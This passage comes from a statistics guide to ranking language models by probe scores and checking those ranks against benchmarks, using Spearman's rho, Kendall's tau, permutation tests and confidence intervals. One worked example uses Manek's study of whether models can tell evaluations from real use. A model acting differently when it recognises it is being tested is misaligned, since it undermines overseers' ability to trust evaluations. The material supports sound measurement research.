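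Averaging each model's scores over the 13 tasks gave a rho of 0.973, and only three pairs of neighbouring models swapped ranks. HyenaDNA's score rose the most with the non-linear probe, by 0.052, which lifted it out of last place.

Probe type mattered more for the learner essays. Gemma 0.3B ranked fourth of the seven models with a linear regression probe (0.659) but last with a neural network classifier (0.555). The three Qwen3 models scored similarly with linear regression, with the smallest slightly ahead, but ranked in order of size with the neural network classifier.

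Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, used two probes to rank the individual numbers in a hidden state by how informative they were. One probe assumed that each number followed a bell curve. It was often the more accurate of the two, partly because it memorised words, but when the numbers did not fit its assumption, it sometimes did worse than always guessing the most common label. In some settings, one probe using numbers in random order beat the other using the numbers that the other's own method ranked highest. A strong score can therefore reflect how well a probe suits the data rather than the quality of what it is scoring.

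A linear probe is a sensible default, and a non-linear probe can serve as a check. If a model rises several places in the ranking under the non-linear probe, its low linear score is weak evidence that it lacks the information.

### Token position and chat template

In most language models, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token of a prompt can reflect the whole prompt. Bernardelle and colleagues probed the hidden state of that token, just before each model began its answer.

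The last token differs between models because instruction-tuned models are trained with a chat template, the markers their developer puts around each message. After the question, one template may end with a line break and another with a marker that opens the model's reply. If an evaluator probes the last word of the question in one model and a template marker in another, the two hidden states come from different stages of preparing an answer. Leaving out the templates creates another problem, because it gives instruction-tuned models a format they were not trained on. It is better to keep the wording of the question the same and put it in each model's own template, as Bernardelle and colleagues did.

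Averaging the hidden states of all the tokens avoids depending on the last one, but models split the same input into different numbers of tokens. Ledneva and colleagues warn that the choice between averaging and using the final token may favour some tokenizers over others. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan used the final token for some models and an average for others, depending on how each was trained, so their ranking partly reflects the difference between the two methods. Scoring every model both ways would show whether the ranking changes with the method.

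### What else the probe could be reading

A probe can score well by learning something other than the construct. For example, a probe meant to detect whether a statement is true may instead detect what the model is about to output. One way to check for this is to give the probe a control task that the construct cannot help with.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a control for probes that predict a word's part of speech. They gave each distinct word a random label from the same 45 categories, and used that label wherever the word appeared. The random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which label goes with which word. They defined selectivity as

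$$\text{selectivity} = \text{score on true labels} - \text{score on random labels}.$$

A linear probe on ELMo, an early language model, scored 97.2% on the true labels and 71.2% on random ones. The difference between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A non-linear probe scored 97.3% on the true labels but 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Its high accuracy on the true labels was much weaker evidence about the model, because the probe could also memorise random labels.

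Selectivity can also reverse a ranking. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer beat its second on accuracy, 97.2% to 96.6%, but the second layer had the higher selectivity, 31.4 to 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes words easier to identify. The same reversal could happen between two models.

The control has to match the shortcut that concerns the evaluator. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes hidden states from a model's written reasoning to predict which ones lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Hidden states from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the true labels among hidden states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any other pattern. Selectivity, measured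 in AUROC, still averaged 0.284 for the Llama 3.1 model and 0.263 for the Qwen 2.5 model, so the probes were detecting more than position.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity on the grounds that Hewitt and Liang's control is unlike real language, since it gives a word such as "love" one fixed label when it can be a noun or a verb. The control rewards pure memorising. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probing method was the least selective of those compared, but the researchers' other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. Selectivity can also distort rankings of models, because subtracting the control score penalises a model whose hidden states make words easy to identify, regardless of how well it represents grammar. It is therefore best to report selectivity beside the raw score and treat a difference between models as firmer if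 it appears in both.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to send someone the labels when that person already has the hidden states. The count is low if a probe can learn the property accurately from few examples. In the version that is easier to run, the sender divides the examples into $S$ blocks, $B_1$ to $B_S$. The first block costs $\log_2 K$ bits per label, where $K$ is the number of possible labels. The sender then fits a probe to everything sent so far, uses it to encode the next block, and repeats:

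$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{S} \, \sum_{j \in B_b} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_b(y_j \mid h_j)}.$$

Here $n_1$ is the number of examples in the first block. The probe fitted to all the blocks before $B_b$ assigns probability $p_b(y_j \mid h_j)$ to the correct label $y_j$ of example $j$, given that example's hidden state $h_j$.

In an invented example, 100 yes-or-no labels are split into blocks of 10, 30 and 60. Encoding the first block takes 10 bits for any model. A probe on model A gives each correct label a probability of 0.8 after 10 examples and 0.95 after 40, so the remaining blocks take $30 \times 0.32$ and $60 \times 0.07$ bits, for a total of about 24. A probe on model B gives each correct label a probability of 0.5 after 10 examples and 0.95 after 40, for a total of about 44 bits. The two probes end up equally good, but the property is easier to learn from model A's hidden states.

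Voita and Titov found that description length changed less than accuracy when they altered the probe's settings. In their main experiment on ELMo, they compared the two measures using a non-linear probe.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, true labels | Accuracy, random labels | Selectivity | Description length, true labels (thousand bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | −2.6 | 173 |
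| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 5.6 | 96 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 7.9 | 115 |

Layer 1 does better on description length and layer 2 does better on selectivity, so the two corrections can give different rankings. An evaluator should choose which correction to treat as the main one before seeing the results. Description length also depends on the number of examples and where the blocks end, so every model needs the same examples in the same order.

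### Text-only baselines

Probes can also pick up on simple features of the text. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan predicted proficiency using only essay length, average sentence length and average word length. These predictions scored 0.446, against an average of 0.587 for the probes. Much of the probes' performance was therefore possible without a language model.

A baseline that uses only the text gives the same number for every model, so subtracting it can't change the ranking. But the baseline shows how much of the scores simple features could explain. If they could explain a lot, the evaluator can balance the items so that those features no longer predict the label, then score the models again.

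A stronger baseline adds the model's own answer, and *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) shows why it is needed. Gemma 4 31B read a description of two branching paths and chose one. The probe then had to pick out, from six candidates, a particular state on the path the model had not chosen. The tasks came in pairs of related versions, and the probe had to be right on both, which would happen about 2.8% of the time by chance. Sion fixed the probe using development data and opened the test data once. The probe was right on 2.0% of 293 pairs, while a baseline using seven features of the text and the model's choice was right on 19.5%.

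A probe score of 0.15 would have been about five times better than chance but still worse than the baseline, so comparing it with chance alone would have been misleading.

The probe's low score did not show that Gemma lacked the information, either. Sion later found that the probe could not reliably identify even states given explicitly in the prompt, so it could not have detected much about the unchosen path. A test on information the model must have is called a positive control. A redesigned probe first scored 0.399 on one, at a layer chosen using validation scores that were close to chance. Another layer reached 0.752, and with more data the probe passed at 0.886. Validation scores are useful for choosing a layer only if the probe is detecting something in the validation data, so Sion used the positive control to choose the layer instead.

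When ranking models by probe score, a positive control should work in every model. If the control fails in one, that model's low score on the construct may only show that the probe doesn't suit that model.

### Transfer to new data

A probe may learn features of its dataset that happen to correlate with the construct. Villuri and colleagues guarded against this by testing on logical structures not used for fitting. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan used a harder test, fitting probes on eight collections of learner essays and testing them on a ninth. The average score fell from 0.587 to 0.379, and the probes' lead over the simple text features shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

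The order of the models changed too. When scores were averaged over the probe types at their best layers, E5-Large rose from fourth to first, overtaking all three Qwen3 models. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan also found that which Qwen3 model was best varied irregularly from layer to layer on new collections, and they declined to say which model represented proficiency best.

The fall in a probe's score on a new dataset has several possible causes, because the new dataset often differs in language, essay topics and graders. Still, a ranking that holds on only one dataset is weak evidence about a general ability. When the benchmark uses items like those the probe was fitted on, the main comparison should use the ordinary test score, and the evaluator should report the ranking on new data beside it.

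### A protocol for one score per model

1. Give every model the same questions in its own chat template, and save the hidden states from every layer at the last token before the answer.
2. Split the items into fitting, validation and test sets, with the same split for every model. Keep related items together, such as all the passages for one query.
3. Fit a regularised linear probe at each layer, and choose each model's layer and regularisation strength on the validation set.
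4. Run a positive control on every model, and leave out of the ranking any model where it fails.
5. Score each model once on the test set. Beside this score, report selectivity, a baseline from the text and the model's answer, and the score on a dataset from another source.
6. Repeat the ranking with a non-linear probe, with hidden states projected to equal dimensions, and with averaged tokens. Report any models that change places.
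7. Estimate the error by drawing groups of related test items at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original test set. Do this 10,000 times, rescoring every model on the same draws. The middle 95% of a model's scores gives its error range.

The evaluator should score every model on the same random draws of test items, because a hard draw can lower all the scores without changing their order. For each pair of models, the evaluator can then count how often one beats the other. If model A wins in 9,800 of 10,000 draws, the order is well supported, but if it wins in 6,000, the two are close to a tie. These draws don't measure the error from fitting the probe, so the evaluator should also refit it on several splits of the data and see how much the scores change.

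## Choosing a rank-correlation statistic for a small set of models

Once every model has a probe score and a behavioural score, the evaluator needs a statistic to measure how well the two rankings agree. Several are available, and they can differ a lot when there are few models, as is usual. Even behavioural benchmarks for agents (models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) cover few models, although they don't need hidden states. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine such benchmarks, with between 13 and 34 models on each.

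### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau

Spearman's rho is based on how far each model moves between the two rankings:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. This gives the same result as calculating Pearson's correlation on the ranks instead of the scores.

Kendall's tau is based on pairs of models. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the two models in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs,

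$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Both statistics are 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. In the earlier table of four invented models, each model's two ranks differ by one, so the squared differences add up to 4 and rho is $1 - 24/60 = 0.6$. Four pairs of models are concordant and two are discordant, so tau is $(4 - 2)/6 \approx 0.33$.

Unlike rho, tau has a simple interpretation when there are no ties, because $(1+\tau)/2$ is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order. A tau of 0.33 means that two-thirds of pairs agree. *Correlation analysis in clinical and experimental studies* gives the example of a tau of 0.60, which means that 80% agree.

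Rho also penalises one long move more than several short ones, because it squares the differences in rank. Suppose a benchmark ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. One probe ranks the same models 2, 1, 4, 3, 5, and another ranks them 3, 1, 2, 4, 5. Each probe orders two pairs of models differently from the benchmark, so tau is 0.6 for both. But rho is 0.8 for the first probe, which swaps two pairs of neighbours, and 0.7 for the second, which moves one model two places.

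Rho is usually further from zero than tau on the same data, so they need different thresholds for "high" agreement. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (Farzi and Dietz, 2025) compares search-system rankings based on language models' relevance labels with rankings based on human labels. For GPT-4o's labels and 35 systems, rho was 0.985 and tau was 0.911. For a much smaller model's labels and 59 systems, rho was 0.880 and tau was 0.717.

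### Eleven models and a test they might recognise

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) provides a real example small enough to work through by hand. Manek studied whether models can tell an evaluation from real use, and scored 11 models from three families by both methods on the same 400 items. The items come from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark of what models know about their own circumstances. Half are labelled "evaluation" and half "deployment" (real use).

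Manek built the probe from a separate set of 203 pairs of evaluation and deployment prompts. The probe's direction at each layer is the difference between two average hidden states, as in the earlier tense example. To score an item, Manek measured how far each token's hidden state lay along this direction and took the average. A model's probe score is its AUROC at the layer where the probe separated the two kinds of item best. Manek chose that layer using the same 400 items instead of separate validation data, and this method favours deeper models.

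For the behavioural score, Manek asked each model to answer "evaluation" or "deployment", searched the reply text for those words, and excluded replies that contained neither. This exclusion affected only the Llama models. The smaller one gave a usable answer to 60% of the items, and the larger one to 97.5%.

Manek reports both scores but no rank correlation between them. The table adds the ranks and the quantities needed to calculate that correlation. Models are listed from highest to lowest probe score, and the last column counts, for each model, how many of those below it also have lower accuracy.

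| Model | Probe AUROC | Rank | Prompted accuracy | Rank | $d$ | $d^2$ | Concordant pairs with models below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 1 | 0.508 | 8 | −7 | 49 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 2 | 0.475 | 11 | −9 | 81 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 3 | 0.492 | 10 | −7 | 49 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 4 | 0.770 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 5 | 0.615 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
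| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 6 | 0.588 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 7 | 0.560 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 8 | 0.515 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 9 | 0.590 | 4 | 5 | 25 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 10 | 0.610 | 3 | 7 | 49 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 11 | 0.507 | 9 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 278, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 278}{11 \times 120} = -0.26.$$

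The last column adds up to 24. Eleven models make 55 pairs, so the other 31 are discordant, and

$$\tau = \frac{24 - 31}{55} = -0.13.$$

The two rankings agree on 44% of pairs, slightly fewer than the 50% expected by chance. Rho is further from zero than tau mainly because four models (Llama 1B, Gemma 9B and the Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters) differ by at least seven places between the rankings. These four account for 228 of the 278 in the sum of squared rank differences, from which rho is calculated.

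Manek concludes that the relationship between the two scores depends on the model family. The probe and the prompt rank the three Gemma models identically, but they agree on the order of only 4 of the 15 pairs of Qwen models.

The correlations also depend on how unusable replies are scored. Counting these replies as wrong answers would lower Llama 1B's accuracy from 0.508 to about 0.305 and Llama 3B's from 0.515 to about 0.502. Rho would then be −0.41 and tau −0.27.

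### Ties

Two models tie when they have the same score. Accuracy on 400 items can only take values 0.0025 apart, so ties are quite likely among models of similar ability. A tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant, which means that the basic tau cannot reach 1 or −1 if there are any ties. Tau-b corrects for this. SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, uses the formula

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T)(C + D + U)}},$$

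where $T$ is the number of pairs tied only on the probe score and $U$ is the number tied only on the behavioural score. Pairs tied on both do not count at all. Without ties, tau-b equals tau.

Rounding is an easy way to create ties by accident. If someone rounded Manek's scores to two decimal places, two pairs would tie on the probe and two others on accuracy. That would leave 23 concordant and 28 discordant pairs, so

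$$\tau_b = \frac{-5}{\sqrt{53 \times 53}} = -0.09,$$

instead of −0.13. The evaluator should therefore calculate the statistic from unrounded scores.

Tau-a, the basic form of tau, is still useful for some data with ties. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, explain that it equals the average tau over every way of breaking the ties. It suits measuring how accurate a ranking is against a reference ranking. Tau-b is the better choice here because it suits comparisons where neither ranking is the reference, as with a probe and a benchmark.

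Breaking ties by an arbitrary rule can make two rankings look more alike than they are. Corsi and Urbano show that this happens when researchers break ties between documents by ID number, because the tied documents end up in the same order in both rankings. Sorting tied models alphabetically would have the same effect.

Rho can handle ties too. Each tied model gets the average of the ranks the tied models would have occupied, so two models tied for second place both get 2.5. The evaluator then calculates Pearson's correlation on the ranks, because the formula with squared differences is valid only without ties.

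When there are ties, tau-b is no longer a proportion of pairs and is hard to interpret, as Laurencelle (2022) points out in *Le tau de Kendall et deux variantes pour mesurer la cohérence*. Reporting the numbers of concordant, discordant and tied pairs alongside tau-b solves this problem.

All these statistics also treat a tiny difference in score as a real one. Qwen 3B scores only 0.001 higher than Qwen 1.5B on the probe, but this pair counts as much towards tau as any other. Five of the 11 models have accuracies within 0.025 of chance, so their order is probably mostly noise.

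### Pearson's r and top-weighted statistics

Pearson's $r$ uses the scores themselves:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}},$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are model $i$'s two scores, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages. It rewards scores that lie close to a straight line. This preserves information that ranks discard, since a gap of 0.15 counts for more than a gap of 0.001. But one unusual model can dominate the result.

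For Manek's models, $r$ is −0.09. Gemma 2B has the highest accuracy, 0.770, well above the next highest, 0.615. If it had scored 0.620 instead, $r$ would be −0.23, but rho and tau would not change because every rank would be the same.

Some evidence on when this matters comes from genetics, where researchers use correlations to find genes that are active together. *Evaluation of critical data processing steps for reliable prediction of gene co-expression* found that rho generally worked better than Pearson's $r$ with fewer than 30 samples, while $r$ worked better with roughly 30 to 100. Its explanation is that extreme values have more influence in small datasets. The same could be true for small sets of models, but the crossover may not be at 30.

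Other statistics give more weight to the top of the ranking. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (Vigna, 2014) shows why this is useful by comparing several ways to rank Wikipedia's pages by importance. The rankings by number of incoming links and by PageRank had very similar top pages, but tau between them was only 0.75 because of noise among the millions of obscure pages. Among pages with only one or two incoming links, tau was 0.31.

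Weighted tau makes some pairs count for more than others. If there are no ties, it is

$$\tau_w = \frac{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\, s_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{1}{r_i} + \frac{1}{r_j},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is 1 for a concordant pair and −1 for a discordant one, and $r_i$ is model $i$'s rank, with 1 at the top. With 11 models, the top two have a weight of 1.5 as a pair and the bottom two have a weight of 0.19, so swapping the top two costs about eight times as much.

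The ranks $r_i$ have to come from one of the rankings, and the choice can change the sign of the result. For Manek's models, weighted tau is −0.30 with the probe's ranks and 0.08 with the accuracy ranks. By default, SciPy averages the two, which gives −0.11. SciPy provides no p-value, because nobody has worked out how weighted tau is distributed for unrelated rankings.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) compares the top of one list with the top of the other, at every depth. If the top $d$ places of the two lists have $X_d$ models in common, then in Corsi and Urbano's notation

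$$\mathrm{RBO} = \frac{1-p}{p} \sum_{d=1}^{\infty} \frac{X_d}{d}\, p^d.$$

The evaluator chooses the persistence $p$, a number between 0 and 1. A small $p$ puts nearly all the weight on the first few places. RBO ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. It can compare lists that contain different items, such as the results of two search engines.

That range is misleading when both lists contain the same few models. Once $d$ reaches 11, both of Manek's lists contain every model, so they overlap completely whatever the order. With $p = 0.9$, their RBO is 0.56. Two random orderings of 11 models would average 0.62, and two completely reversed ones would score 0.48, so 0.56 does not indicate moderate agreement. With $p = 0.5$, the RBO for Manek's models falls to 0.05, because the two lists have no model in common in their top three places. Vigna also points out that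 RBO is not technically a correlation. A correlation should take its lowest value, usually −1, when one list is the reverse of the other, but RBO is defined on infinite lists, which cannot be reversed.

A top-weighted statistic makes sense if the evaluator only wants to pick the best few models. If the evaluator wants to know whether two methods agree about the whole set, weighting makes the result depend on even fewer models, which is a serious drawback when there are only 11.

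### The choice between tau and rho

The main argument for tau is that it is easy to interpret. Readers need no statistical background to understand "The two rankings agree on 24 of 55 pairs", and they can see immediately how little data there is.

Tau also behaves well in small samples. If two rankings are unrelated and have no ties, its distribution is symmetric around 0, and Laurencelle gives the variance as

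$$\sigma^2 = \frac{4n + 10}{9n(n-1)}.$$

The standard deviation is therefore 0.41 with 5 models, 0.23 with 11 and 0.11 with 40. The distribution quickly approaches a normal curve as the number of models grows. For example, *StatsDirect's Kendall's Tau Distribution* gives an exact probability of 0.0233 that two unrelated rankings of 10 items have a tau of at least 0.511. A normal approximation corrected for tau's discrete steps gives 0.025.

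Rho's standard deviation for unrelated rankings is $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.50 with 5 models, 0.32 with 11 and 0.16 with 40. A rho of 0.3 across 11 models could therefore easily arise by chance. When two scores are positively correlated, rho also tends to be lower in small samples than in large ones. For example, if both scores are normally distributed and their underlying Pearson correlation is 0.8, rho would be about 0.79 in a very large set of models but would average only 0.73 in sets of 10. Tau would average 0.59 in sets of any size. *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau in Normal and Contaminated Normal (2010)* used simulations to compare four methods of estimating an underlying correlation, and found that the one based on rho was the most biased with 10 and 20 observations.

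Rho also has advantages. It uses more of the information in the ranks, and a model that falls from second to last may well deserve a larger penalty than a few swaps between neighbours. With five models, rho has 21 possible values and tau has 11, so a test based on rho can sometimes get closer to its intended error rate. Rho also makes results easier to compare with other work that uses it, such as Epoch AI's benchmark correlations.

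The resemblance of tau's distribution to a normal curve also matters less than it once did. *Improving the error rates of the Begg and Mazumdar test*, about a test for publication bias in medical research, points out that computers can now calculate rho's exact distribution, so a good approximation is unnecessary.

On balance, tau is the better main statistic for a small set because it is easier to interpret, and rho is a useful addition. A large difference between tau and rho usually means that a few models moved many places between the two rankings, as in Manek's data.

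### The exact permutation test

An evaluator also needs to know how often unrelated rankings would agree as closely as the real ones, which a permutation test can show. If the two scores are unrelated, any model's probe score could equally well have gone with any model's behavioural score. The evaluator therefore keeps one set of scores fixed, puts the other in every possible order, and calculates the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of orders that give a statistic at least as far from zero as the real one.

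Four models can be ranked in only 24 orders. One gives perfect agreement and one gives perfect reversal, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/24, or 0.083, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Five models can be ranked in 120 orders, and perfect agreement gives a p-value of 2/120, or 0.017. But swapping two neighbouring models raises this to 10/120, or 0.083, so five models can reach the threshold only with perfect agreement or perfect reversal.

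The two-sided test counts strong disagreement as well as strong agreement. An evaluator who commits in advance to looking only for agreement can use a one-sided test. Perfect agreement on the ranking of four models would then give a p-value of 1/24, or 0.042, which is still weak evidence. For the perfect agreement on the ranking of Manek's three Gemma models, the one-sided p-value is 1/6.

Manek's 11 models have 39,916,800 possible orders. In 25,869,896 of them, tau is at least as far from zero as −0.13, so the two-sided p-value is 0.65. The p-value for rho is about 0.43. Neither result is good evidence of any relationship between the rankings, but with so few models, the confidence intervals are too wide to rule one out.

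Trying every order is impractical for a larger set, since 20 models can be ordered in about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ ways. A random sample of 100,000 orders is accurate enough for most purposes.

Statistical software sometimes reports approximate p-values by default. *SciPy's Kendall's tau test* explains that SciPy can calculate an exact p-value for tau only when there are no ties, and recommends a permutation test for small samples with ties. SciPy's default p-value for rho is accurate only with more than about 500 observations. For two perfectly correlated rankings of five models, it is 0, while the exact value is 0.017.

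For data without ties, an evaluator can also look up the smallest correlation that reaches significance. The values below come from the University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs* and *Upper Critical Values for Kendall's Rank Correlation Coefficient τ̂*. The last column converts the tau values into numbers of model pairs.

| Models | Smallest rho with two-sided p ≤ 0.05 | Smallest tau with two-sided p ≤ 0.05 | Pairs that must agree |
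| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | none | none | none |
| 5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 10 of 10 |
| 6 | 0.886 | 0.867 | 14 of 15 |
| 8 | 0.738 | 0.643 | 23 of 28 |
| 10 | 0.648 | 0.511 | 34 of 45 |
| 11 | 0.618 | 0.491 | 41 of 55 |
| 20 | 0.447 | 0.326 | 126 of 190 |
| 40 | 0.313 | 0.218 | 475 of 780 |

With 11 models, the two rankings must agree on the order of about three-quarters of the pairs for their correlation to be significant. With 40 models, 61% is enough, so two rankings can be significantly correlated and still disagree on nearly two pairs in five.

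The permutation test assumes that the models are interchangeable. Six of Manek's 11 models come from one family, so the uncertainty is probably greater than the test implies.

### Which statistic to report

The best choice depends mainly on the number of models:

- **Four or fewer:** Show the scores and count the pairs that agree. A two-sided test is pointless.
- **Five to seven:** Report tau, the number of pairs that agree and the exact p-value. Only perfect or nearly perfect agreement can be significant, so a non-significant result says very little.
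- **Eight to about 20:** Use tau as the main statistic and report rho beside it, with permutation p-values for both.
- **About 20 to 40:** Either tau or rho works well as the main statistic. Pearson's $r$ is a reasonable addition if a plot of the scores shows no extreme models and the size of the differences matters.

If there are ties, the evaluator should replace tau with tau-b, calculate rho from average ranks, and report how many pairs are tied. The evaluator should also get the p-values from a permutation test that keeps the ties, because the table of critical values is for data without them.

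The evaluator should choose the main statistic before seeing the results, whatever the number of models. The p-values for rho and tau can fall on opposite sides of 0.05 for the same data, so an evaluator who calculates both and reports the more favourable one will find significant agreement too often.

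## How much a weak correlation can show

The two rankings of Manek's eleven models have a rho of −0.26 and a tau of −0.13. Unrelated rankings would often give values this close to zero, but related rankings could too if there were too few models, the scores were noisy, a few models were unusual, or the mix of families and sizes hid the relationship. Manek's table is detailed enough to check each of these explanations at least roughly. Manek published the scores, but not the correlations, intervals and error estimates calculated from them below.

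### Too few models

A different sample of eleven models would have given a different rho. A 95% confidence interval is a range that allows for this variation. If the sampling were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the correlation in the whole population of models.

Correlations can't go beyond −1 or 1, so the error around a strong one is lopsided. Fisher's transformation fixes this by stretching the scale near the ends:

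$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}.$$

On the new scale the error roughly follows a normal curve. For Pearson's $r$ its variance is $1/(n-3)$, as *Comparing Seventeen Interval Estimates for a Bivariate Normal Correlation Coefficient* (2014) sets out. Rho is slightly noisier in small samples, and a common correction makes the variance 6% larger, so the interval is

$$z \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1.06}{n-3}}.$$

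For the eleven models, $z$ is −0.27 and the margin is 0.71. The interval runs from −0.98 to 0.44 on the stretched scale, which converts to a rho between −0.75 and 0.42. The data are compatible with a strong negative relationship, a moderate positive one, or none.

The same method, with a variance of $0.437/(n-4)$, gives an interval for tau from −0.55 to 0.35. In a much larger set of similar models, the two rankings might agree on from 23% to 67% of pairs.

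These intervals are approximate. *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (2025) recommends Fisher's transformation because it made intervals more accurate in smaller samples with strong correlations. *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations* (Bonett and Wright, 2000) proposed a better standard error for rho, but here it only moves the upper end from 0.42 to 0.41. All the usual approximations are poor with fewer than about 25 observations. A more cautious calculation replaces 1.96 with 2.26, from the t distribution, and widens the interval to between −0.80 and 0.50.

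An evaluator can also work out in advance how many models a study needs. Power is the chance that a study finds a significant correlation when a real one of a given size exists. For 80% power with a two-sided test, the approximate number of models is

$$n = 3 + 1.06\left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{z_\rho}\right)^2,$$

where $z_\rho$ is the Fisher transformation of the true rho.

| True rho | Models needed for 80% power |
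| --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 31 |
| 0.7 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 10 |

A rule of thumb in MRC CBU's *Table of sample sizes required for tests* gives similar numbers. By this rule, $8/r^2$ observations are enough for at least 80% power with Pearson's $r$, which comes to 89 for a correlation of 0.3 and 32 for 0.5.

With eleven models, a study has 80% power only if the true rho is at least about 0.77. If the true rho were 0.5, a study of this size would produce a significant result only about a third of the time. So the lack of significance in Manek's data is weak evidence against a moderate correlation.

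Showing that two rankings are nearly unrelated takes even more models. A study would need about 100 models for an observed rho of 0 to have an interval from −0.2 to 0.2. All these numbers are optimistic, because the formulas assume independent observations (NIVEDI, *Sample Size Calculator*) and models from one family are not independent.

### Noise in the scores

Noise in either score also weakens a correlation. Suppose each model has a true score, which it would get on an endless supply of similar items, and that its observed score adds a random error:

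$$x = T_x + e_x, \qquad y = T_y + e_y.$$

Here $x$ is the probe score and $y$ the behavioural score. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores and to each other, they make each set of scores more spread out but do not change the covariance between them. The reliability of the probe score is the share of its variance that comes from true differences between models:

$$R_x = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(T_x)}{\operatorname{Var}(T_x) + \operatorname{Var}(e_x)},$$

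and $R_y$ is the same for the behavioural score. The observed correlation is the covariance divided by the observed standard deviations, so

$$r_{xy} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(T_x, T_y)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(x)\operatorname{Var}(y)}} = r_{T_xT_y}\sqrt{R_x R_y}.$$

This is the attenuation formula, which Charles Spearman published in 1904. It is exact for Pearson's $r$ but only approximate for rho. Even if the true scores were perfectly correlated, the observed ones would correlate at only about $\sqrt{R_xR_y}$.

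The ceiling can be very low. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares language models' judgements about occupations with human ratings. When the researchers split the human raters into random halves, the two halves' average ratings for each occupation correlated at only 0.049. The Spearman–Brown formula, $2r/(1+r)$, converts this into a reliability of 0.093 for all the raters together, so even a perfect measure of the true ratings would correlate with the observed ones at only about $\sqrt{0.093} = 0.30$. When the researchers grouped occupations into families, the reliability was 0.731. They caution that the ceiling depends on the formula's assumptions. Individual results can exceed a ceiling by chance, as *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) notes.

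For Manek's models, we can estimate reliability from the number of items. An accuracy of $p$ on $N$ items has an error variance of about $p(1-p)/N$. With 400 items and an average accuracy of 0.57, the error variance is about 0.0006, or a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. The eleven accuracies have a variance of 0.0070, so their reliability is about $1 - 0.0006/0.0070 = 0.91$. A similar calculation for the probe's AUROC gives 0.89.

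The ceiling is therefore about 0.90, and a true correlation of 0.5 would on average show up as 0.45. Noise from the choice of items explains very little of the weak correlation. It could make the correlation negative only by chance, because independent errors on average pull correlations towards zero but not past it.

### Noise that item counts miss

That estimate covers only the error from using these 400 items rather than others like them. Manek gave every model the same prompt and warns that other wordings could change the accuracies. The choice of layer and the 203 prompt pairs used to build the probe also add noise.

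Suppose that rewording the prompt would shift each model's accuracy by its own random amount, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points (a variance of 0.0016). The 4 points are invented, but not extreme. The reliability of the accuracies as a measure of ability across prompts would then fall from 0.91 to about 0.68. Testing more items with the same prompt could raise it to at most 0.75.

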